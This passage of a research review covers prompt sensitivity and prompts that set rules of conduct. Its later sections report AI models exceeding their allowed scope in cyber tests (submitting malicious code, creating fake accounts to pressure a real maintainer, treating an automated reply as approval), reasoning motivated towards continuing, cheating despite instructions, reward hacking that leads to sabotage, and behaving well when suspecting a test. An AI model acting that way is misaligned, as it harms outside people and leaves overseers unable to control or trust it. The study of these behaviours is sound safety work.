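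Part of that last figure reflects the move from one requirement to three. However, once the third had been added, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had started with all three, so adding them gradually also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall, but its accuracy ended below 60% in both conditions with three requirements. The exact levels are approximate because a language model judged the responses, and it was right about 94% of the time in a check.

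Replacing an old requirement with a new one restored accuracy to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before. This suggests that the models could still follow new instructions late in a conversation but had trouble keeping to old ones. Kutomanov also describes an experiment called MMMT-IF that supports this, in which repeating all the current requirements at the end of a long conversation raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

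OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can take in new requirements during a task without dropping the broader goal. Canaverde and colleagues did not test that model, and most of the models they did test were open models from 2025, so current leading models may keep following instructions for longer.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Software developers now write many of their instructions for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md, which an agent reads at the start of every task. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help. The researchers gave four coding agents 138 real programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent worked with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. They also tested model-generated files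 on 300 tasks from better-known projects.

The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4%, and generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks. The difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, but neither kind differed significantly from having no file. Generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

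The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But this additional work rarely turned a failure into a success. Overviews of the project, which agent developers recommend, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise including only what an agent could not learn from the project itself, such as an unusual convention.

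*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, although it could not rule out gains smaller than about 10 to 15 points. Supplying the context selectively did reduce unnecessary full test runs. Both studies measured whether the code worked, so they may have missed other benefits, such as code that follows a team's conventions.

Outdated instruction files can cause more problems when a model follows instructions more closely. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to AGENTS.md and skill files than earlier models, and strongly recommends checking them. Provencher writes in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that earlier models needed encouragement to test their work, but GPT-6 Astra tests without being told, so an old rule encouraging tests can lead to needless testing. Provencher adds that a strongly worded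 rule about asking permission, written to restrain an earlier model, can make GPT-6 Astra stop where the user would have wanted it to continue. These are practical observations without measurements, but they fit Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents follow such files even when doing so does not help them solve the task.

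## Changes of format and phrasing that should not matter

The WISE tests of word-count instructions compared whole sentences that differed in grammar and length, but much smaller changes can also alter a model's answers. Without changing the task, a developer might write "QUESTION-" instead of "Question:", number the answer options instead of lettering them, or leave a stray space at the end of the prompt. The wording of a question can affect people's answers too, but few people would answer differently because a dash had replaced a colon. Researchers disagree about how much such changes still matter for current models, partly because they measure prompt sensitivity in different ways.

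### Measuring prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure is the spread, which is the difference between the model's highest and lowest accuracy when it is tested on the same questions with several equivalent prompts. The standard deviation across prompts uses all the scores, so it depends less on one unusually bad prompt. Both measures use averages over many questions. A tester can also count how many individual questions flip, meaning that the model gets them right with some prompts and wrong with others.

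These measures can disagree completely. In the invented scores below, a model answers five questions under three phrasings, and 1 stands for a correct answer:

| Question | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

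Phrasing changes whether three of the five questions, including question 2, are answered correctly. The bottom row doesn't show this, because the spread and standard deviation across phrasings are both zero.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a formula that separates the two sources of variation in a table like this:

total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within a question

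The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large when answers to the same question change with the prompt. A question with two correct answers out of three has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.222, and questions 1 and 5 have zero variance, so the average variance within a question is 0.133. The variance of the questions' averages is 0.107, which makes a total of 0.240. Romanou and colleagues call the share of the total that comes from within questions the brittleness score, which is about 56% here.

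Some changes in a model's answer come from random sampling rather than the prompt's wording. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models to choose between two actions and ran each prompt four times. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash switched between the two actions on 35% to 38% of prompts. A test of prompt sensitivity therefore has to repeat each prompt or use greedy decoding, or it will count random variation as an effect of wording.

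### FormatSpread

The best-known early evidence comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best and worst prompt formats for a task.

The program generates formats from a grammar, a set of rules for combining parts. A basic field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields together, as in "Passage: … || Answer: …", or list answer options with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats are considered equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors. The program can therefore change capitals, separators, spacing and numbering, but it never replaces "Passage" with another word. It also avoids unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each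 descriptor when the fields share a line.

Testing every format on every question would be expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, a single task would need 320,000 answers. FormatSpread instead treats the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy. It then repeats these steps:

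1. Draw one random value from each format's distribution.
2. Choose the format with the highest value and test it on a small batch of new questions.
3. Update that format's distribution with the results.

Formats that do well get more tests. A format with few results still has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high value and is tested again. The program spends half its budget looking for the best format this way and the other half looking for the worst, by choosing the lowest value instead. On GPT-3.5, the search cost less than $10 per task on average.

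Sclar and colleagues ran the program on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept each prompt's solved examples and their order fixed, so only the format changed. With just ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Larger models, additional examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem.

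Changing the format could also change which of two models scored higher. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so a researcher who had tried only one format could have confidently reported either model as better.

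The 76-point gap is an extreme case, about ten times the median, and comes from a model that is now old and small. It is also unclear whether such gaps reflect the model's answers or how software scored them.

### Wrong answers or rigid scoring?

Many benchmarks mark answers by fixed rules, such as searching the response for an exact string or comparing the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model write anything. A model can then lose points for a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such marking accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies, since a new prompt can change the form of an answer without changing its meaning.

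Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The results for Gemma 2 9B show the problem most clearly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when software compared the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the researchers instead had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the model's written answers and judge whether they matched the correct ones, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation fell to about half a point.

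Rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rankings were already stable with rule-based marking, whose rules could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. This suggests that rigid marking causes the instability, and that automatic marking can work well if it accepts different forms of the same answer.

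A language model used as a judge also works from a prompt, so its judgments may be sensitive to how that prompt is phrased or formatted. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark for this sensitivity. Hua and colleagues did get nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and they also had people mark a sample of the answers.

That human marking supports only part of Hua and colleagues' argument. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They emphasise that 73% of questions received the same verdict every time. But the other 27% received different verdicts under different templates, even though people were judging the meaning and the models used greedy decoding. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. On ARC-Challenge it was 14%, even though the answers came from Gemma 2, whose average accuracy hardly moved once the judge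 could recognise correct answers. As in the invented table, but to a lesser degree, individual answers changed between right and wrong while the average stayed steady.

Comparing option probabilities sometimes shows less sensitivity to format than scoring written answers does. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on 52 tasks with the same kinds of format change as FormatSpread. All eight were more sensitive when they had to write an answer that matched the expected one exactly. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with option probabilities, almost the reverse of the pattern that Hua and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the prompts included two solved examples in the same format as the question, which would have shown the model what kind of option label to expect.

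Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. Accuracy varied even more across formats when the researchers instead checked whether a model's written answer began with the expected text. Neither method accounts for meaning, so the 76-point gap is weak evidence that LLaMA-2-13B lost the ability to do the task when the format changed.

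### Results for newer models

Average accuracy depends much less on format in stronger models. Seleznyov and colleagues found an average spread of 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B on ten of their tasks, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The two stronger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, covers a wider range of changes. It alters questions from existing benchmarks in four ways. The first damages words with typos, extra spaces, and splits or merges, and deletes small words such as "the". The second pads the start and end of the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. The third adds text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and the fourth uses GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. A language model and people checked the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial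 information.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
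| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change does less harm. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%. The models had to answer with only a letter, so some of the drops may come from responses in the wrong form, as Hua and colleagues would predict.

Paraphrasing had little effect on any model in the table except GPT-5, which ran with its reasoning set to a minimum. Damaged words lowered every model's performance. A reader can usually guess the word behind a typo, but the typo can give the model quite different tokens. Romanou and colleagues add that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be unusually easy to handle because they tend to standardise the language. People's own rewordings might cause more trouble.

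Several small faults together can lower accuracy much more than one alone. Some combinations of two changes to the same MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by up to about 45%. Writing out reasoning steps before answering helped only slightly. Across three kinds of word damage, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it reasoned first. The newest models in the main test date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may cope better.

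The prompt accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from any randomness in the output.

A test by Li and colleagues points in the other direction. Each question describes two things in the same mild situation, such as a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader that has fallen in beside it, and asks the model which it would deal with first. To check that the results did not depend on wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase all 285 questions. Two other models checked the paraphrases and rejected 23, mainly because they changed the meaning or barely changed the wording. Four models then answered the remaining 262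 four times each.

The rate at which models chose the person or animal changed by −3.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, +2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash, −1.1 for Kimi K3 and −5.6 for Jev 1.13, a model that returns a choice instead of text. None of these changes was statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for Jev runs from −22.3 to +9.8, so the test could have missed a substantial shift. The test also compared overall rates, which can stay the same while individual choices flip. Li and colleagues say that it does not rule out effects from other rewordings.

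On this evidence, a change of punctuation or a careful paraphrase is unlikely to move a leading model's average score by tens of points. The best-supported findings are that typos lower performance, as they did for every model in Brittlebench, and that results on single questions can flip, as Hua and colleagues' human markers confirmed. The Wharton test of "please" against "I order you" also found large shifts on single questions, although the average stayed steady.

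### Why no phrasing is best for every question

If one phrasing were simply better than the others, a developer could find it by testing and then use it for everything. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measured how far this is from the truth. The method compares two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst phrasing for each question, averaged over all questions. The global gap is the ordinary spread between the phrasings' overall scores. The share of sensitivity that a fixed ranking of phrasings cannot explain is

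interaction share = 1 − global gap / local gap

In the invented table, three of the five questions flip, so the local gap is 0.6. The global gap is zero, so the interaction share is 100%. If phrasing C had instead failed on all three of those questions while A and B got them right, both gaps would be 0.6 and the share would be zero. The developer could then solve the problem by dropping phrasing C.

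Sadrieh fine-tuned four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 datasets, with 5 to 15 phrasings for each. The interaction share averaged 54%, so a comparison of overall scores would miss more than half of the average gap between the best and worst phrasing of a question. The share was above 70% on a test of whether one statement follows from another. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a test of how a description continues, because a few phrasings there did badly on most questions.

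The share was lower in the larger models, falling from 66% to 41% in the Qwen family and from 57% to 53% in the Llama family. It may differ in leading models, which are far larger. The main score also measures the overlap in wording between the answer and a reference, so Hua and colleagues' objection could apply, although all the outputs Sadrieh inspected by hand were in the expected form.

### Explanations

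To a person, two equivalent prompts amount to the same question. To a model, they are different lists of tokens, and nothing in the design of a transformer forces it to treat them alike. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe mathematically how far the outputs can differ. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal vectors for two prompts at some layer, and let Δh be the difference between them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line, and here it gives

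change in log p(answer) ≈ g · Δh

where the gradient g records how strongly the answer's log probability responds to a small change in each part of the vector. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a limit on the size of the change:

|change in log p(answer)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The output can therefore change a lot only if the vectors are far apart or the model is very responsive to small differences. If ‖g‖ is 0.02 and ‖Δh‖ is 70, the upper limit is 1.4, which would allow the answer's probability to change by a factor of about four, for example from 20% to 80%. The actual change may be much smaller.

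In the language models tested, the vectors for equivalent prompts moved apart. Liu and Chu had expected a good network to bring equivalent inputs together, as an image classifier does with different pictures of a cat. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Typos pushed the vectors further apart than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases had the smallest effect. The order of harm was the same for Claude Opus 4.5 in Brittlebench.

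Forcing the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer made the output less sensitive, so the distance between them seems to help cause the sensitivity. It is less clear how much of the sensitivity the distance explains. Vectors in transformers tend to get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance even if the model treated the two prompts no more differently than before. The largest model in the study had four billion parameters, and the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as the vectors move apart.

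A related explanation is that models group prompts by wording instead of meaning. Sadrieh cites work by Aissi and colleagues that found this pattern in models' internal vectors. Two different questions that share many words could then be closer together than two phrasings of the same question.

Sadrieh attributes this sensitivity to phrasing to training. For each training example, a gradient gives the adjustment to every weight that would make the right answer more likely. When Sadrieh calculated separate gradients for several phrasings of the same examples in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings gave opposite adjustments for 57% of the weights. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

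A weight counts as a conflict even if only one phrasing differs from the rest, so the 57% figure makes the disagreement sound larger than it is. Overall, the gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Developers cannot yet use any of these explanations to predict which phrasing will fail on a particular question.

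### Remedies and their measured gains

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on the same models and tasks. Batch calibration, which required the least computation, is similar to the correction that Zhao and colleagues made with "N/A" inputs. It estimates a model's bias towards each label from a batch of real inputs and subtracts it. It raised average accuracy on all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread on six. But it has the same limitations as the earlier correction, and its performance dropped more than that of the alternatives when 90% of the answers belonged to one class.

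Another remedy is to ask the same question in several formats and combine the answers. Averaging the probabilities reduced the spread significantly on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. A majority vote is less affected by one bad format and doesn't need access to the probabilities. On the ten tasks used for the stronger models, voting reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 points to 1.8 and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8.

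Voting raised accuracy by only 0.1 points in both cases, perhaps because it reinforces whichever answer most phrasings already produce, even a wrong one. If each of five phrasings has an independent 70% chance of producing the right answer, a vote among them will be right about 84% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the vote will be right about 32% of the time. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for every question by the number of phrasings.

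Training on varied prompts, a potentially more permanent solution, has had mixed results. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned the eight open models on data in many formats. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread narrowed significantly on only one model and widened on another. Sadrieh likewise found that training on shuffled paraphrases raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single phrasing, but did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. In two small models, adding more phrasings did improve consistency, though each extra one tended to help less.

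Sadrieh then tried to resolve the conflicts between gradients. For each weight, the method ignores the smallest gradients, finds the direction with the most total support, and averages only the gradients that point that way. This roughly halved the variation within questions in the two smallest models. It did not have this advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights to save computing power.

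A model can become more consistent without giving better answers. Sadrieh looked at six questions that an ordinarily trained model had answered especially inconsistently. After training with the new method, the model gave the same answer under every phrasing for four of them, but it was now wrong every time on at least one question.

### Benchmark scores from a single prompt

A published benchmark score often comes from one prompt. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference that someone wants to measure. In the tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.0 point for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 for DeepSeek V3 on a typical task. If a format affects the two models independently, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

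√(1.0² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 points

A two-point lead with one format is then only slightly more than one standard deviation and could easily disappear with another format. DeepSeek V3's actual lead averages 11.7 points, which is much too large to disappear that way. Averaging over ten formats would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.6 points, so a two-point lead would be unlikely to come from the choice of formats alone.

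Models with similar scores do change places in practice. In Brittlebench, a single kind of change to the prompts altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Sadrieh also describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues, with 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. Such studies led to multi-prompt evaluation, which scores each model on a set of equivalent prompts. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats. Hua and colleagues recommend judging answers by their meaning, which removes some of the variation.

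The best summary depends on what the score is for. A company that will always use the same prompt needs to know how well the model does with that prompt. A public ranking should use an average over several prompts, since its readers will write their own. Where a single failure would be serious, the worst result matters more than the average.

For a strong model with flexible marking, one prompt can give a good estimate of average accuracy. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, Hua and colleagues found standard deviations of about 0.5 to 2 points on ARC-Challenge. But testers cannot learn from one prompt how many answers would flip between right and wrong if the phrasing changed. A model with 90% accuracy might get the same tenth of the questions wrong every time, or different questions wrong with each phrasing. Testers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the result for each question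 under each prompt. Publishing the share that flip would add little work to a multi-prompt test.

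## Prompts that set rules of conduct

Prompts often set rules for how a model should behave as well as describe its task. A company might tell its chatbot never to insult anyone, or tell a coding agent to stay out of other people's systems. With such rules, the model's worst behavior usually matters more than its average behavior. Results so far are uneven. A few lines of text drastically changed one chatbot's conduct, but 16 added statements of fact did not stop another model from attacking a stranger's software project.

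### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users of the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology posted on X four days later, xAI blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had accidentally put old instructions back into Grok's prompt. The company said the underlying language model was not the cause.

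xAI experimented with removing instructions to find the ones responsible, and named three. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values in some cases and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

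None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and in a thread about gardening they would probably have done little harm. Their effect depended on the rest of the prompt, which included other users' posts. Telling a model to match the tone of an extremist thread in effect tells it to sound like an extremist, and also gives the thread more weight as a clue to what kind of text comes next. A human employee told to match customers' tone would normally assume that the employer still didn't want racist abuse.

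xAI's account has limits as evidence. The company had an interest in finding a narrow cause, and it did not report how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. The account also explains what triggered the posts better than why the model was so easily triggered. Another model might have responded to the same lines with nothing worse than bad jokes.

### When the model knows the facts and acts anyway

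The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the opposite problem in July 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

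Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that a rule against this was needed for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended. The natural follow-up was to test whether more information or an explicit rule would have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 started from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, each implying or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Even with all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs.

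When the summary contained about four of these statements, the model, if asked separately, usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it did not apply this judgement while working on the task.

Its reasoning suggests why the extra facts had so little effect. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its arguments were poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although many human developers keep such files. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found all supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded task completion too strongly, but they had no access to the training data, which could confirm it.

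### Explicit prohibitions

A direct order worked much better than the facts alone, which had left the model to work out that it should stop. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs.

GPT-6 Astra responded similarly to an explicit limit. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model simulated security challenges whose instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. The list did not include the public internet. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, the model acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," it did so in 4 of 49.

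A sentence that prevents most violations is worth including in a prompt, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone. With the sentence included, Mythos 5 still broke rules in 12% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 8%, and with so few runs the true rates could plausibly be as high as 31% and 20%. If an agent breaks a rule in 8% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation passes 50% by the ninth run. Most real tasks are far less provocative than these, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but a company may run its agents thousands of times a day.

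GPT-6 Astra also sometimes treated a stock reply as permission, though nobody had meant it that way. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the user to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. No user was present, so the software always sent the same reply, telling the model to proceed to the next step using its best judgement. After a request for approval, this reply looked like a "yes". Souly and colleagues found that the model treated it as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

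Models also break explicit rules against cheating. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its task after the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. One case doesn't show how often models break such rules, but cheating itself is common. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

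### Inoculation prompting

A rule in an ordinary prompt stops having any effect once the prompt is gone, but a prompt used during training can have a lasting effect because training changes the model's weights. Researchers have found that, surprisingly, a model can show less of a bad behaviour later if the training prompt asks for it.

The technique addresses a common problem with fine-tuning, which is that models learn more from their training examples than developers intend. In a phenomenon called emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained to write code with security flaws also starts giving hostile or harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent such side effects as follows:

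1. Take the training examples and leave the questions and answers unchanged.
2. Add a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples as usual.
4. Remove the added prompt and use the model normally.

The simplest test used maths questions with answers in Spanish and all capital letters. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these examples, learned both habits and applied them to other questions. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

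In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half made the model answer reliably in French.

The same method worked on emergent misalignment. The researchers used three sets of examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes in the arts, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 more broadly misaligned. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" described general malice, and training with it greatly reduced the broader misalignment in each case. The models still learned the narrow habits, so the one trained on insecure code went on writing it.

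Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used training prompts that described the unwanted behaviour. For example, to stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they changed the prompts to request code that works only on the test cases provided. Across four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour, with little loss of the desired skills. They also found that a prompt tends to work better as an inoculation if it strongly brings out the behaviour before training, which gives a way to choose prompts in advance.

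Both papers tested the method on fine-tuning with example answers. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it also works in reinforcement learning. They trained models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. The models learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. When a line in the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, this wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time.

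### Why permission in training can help

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the training examples less surprising. Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss is −log p, and the push to raise that token's score is

push = 1 − p

Suppose, for simplicity, that a single token decides whether an answer is in Spanish. Without the prompt, the model might give the Spanish token a probability of 0.01, so training pushes it towards Spanish with a strength of 0.99. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability might be 0.95, which leaves a push of 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model still gives them a low probability and learns them from training.

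The explanation for emergent misalignment is similar to the careless programmer example. When a model is trained to write flawed code for no stated reason, the flaws are evidence that the assistant has bad intentions. If the prompt already describes a malicious assistant, that description explains the flaws, so there is less reason to change the assistant's default character.

Some of the evidence supports this account directly. A prompt that told the model its code often contained subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt that did not mention errors failed. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small open model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it probably would not have done before the model learned about Bob. The effect was weaker in a matching test with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals,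 so the account is incomplete.

Choosing the words is also tricky. Prompts that mentioned "malice" almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, while prompts that mentioned only being "evil" were somewhat less effective. In GPT-4.1, the inoculation against Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capital letters, and the researchers could not explain why.

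A more serious limit is that the unwanted behaviour can come back. Tan and colleagues could fairly easily bring out misalignment in their inoculated models with a new system prompt, even one that only described the security of the code the model writes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt were misaligned under various system prompts, including a benign one. The models may still have learned to show the behaviour when certain cues are present. A tester who used only the default prompt could easily miss it.

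### What one prompt can show in a safety test

AISI's broader tests show how much the starting prompt can matter. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did. The reasons in the table are the most common ones:

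| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
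| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the 100 challenges, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might well have gone further in an easier scenario. In the replay of the July incident, which began with an attack already under way, GPT-5.5 frequently continued. So did Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had scored 1% or less in the challenges. The two tests counted slightly different things, since preparing an attack was enough to count as continuing in the replay. Even so, the table alone would give a badly mistaken picture of how these three models behave when their prompt describes an attack in progress. Opus 5.5 did not attack in either test.

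The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging, but these models may have behaved well partly because they suspected that they were in a test of alignment. They were much more likely to suspect this than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

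However, a model's statement that it is in a simulation is not enough reason to dismiss its bad behaviour. Mythos 5 produced such a statement during the original incident, when its target was a real person. OpenAI has also found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

Asking a model which actions would be wrong is an even weaker test. In the replay, six of seven models frequently continued the attack under conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

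A violation in a safety test therefore shows that a model can behave that way under at least one prompt. A clean result is harder to extend to other prompts. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, its true rate in similar scenarios is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rate could be higher under a different system prompt, or after a summary that describes an attack as half finished.

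## Prompts found by automatic search

People wrote most of the prompts in the experiments so far, and researchers usually compared only a dozen or so wordings. Software can compare hundreds. Automatic prompt optimization is a search for the prompt that earns the highest average score on a sample of questions with known answers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, write the problem in roughly this form:

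best prompt = argmax over P of (1/N) ∑ᵢ score(model's answer to P and qᵢ, aᵢ)

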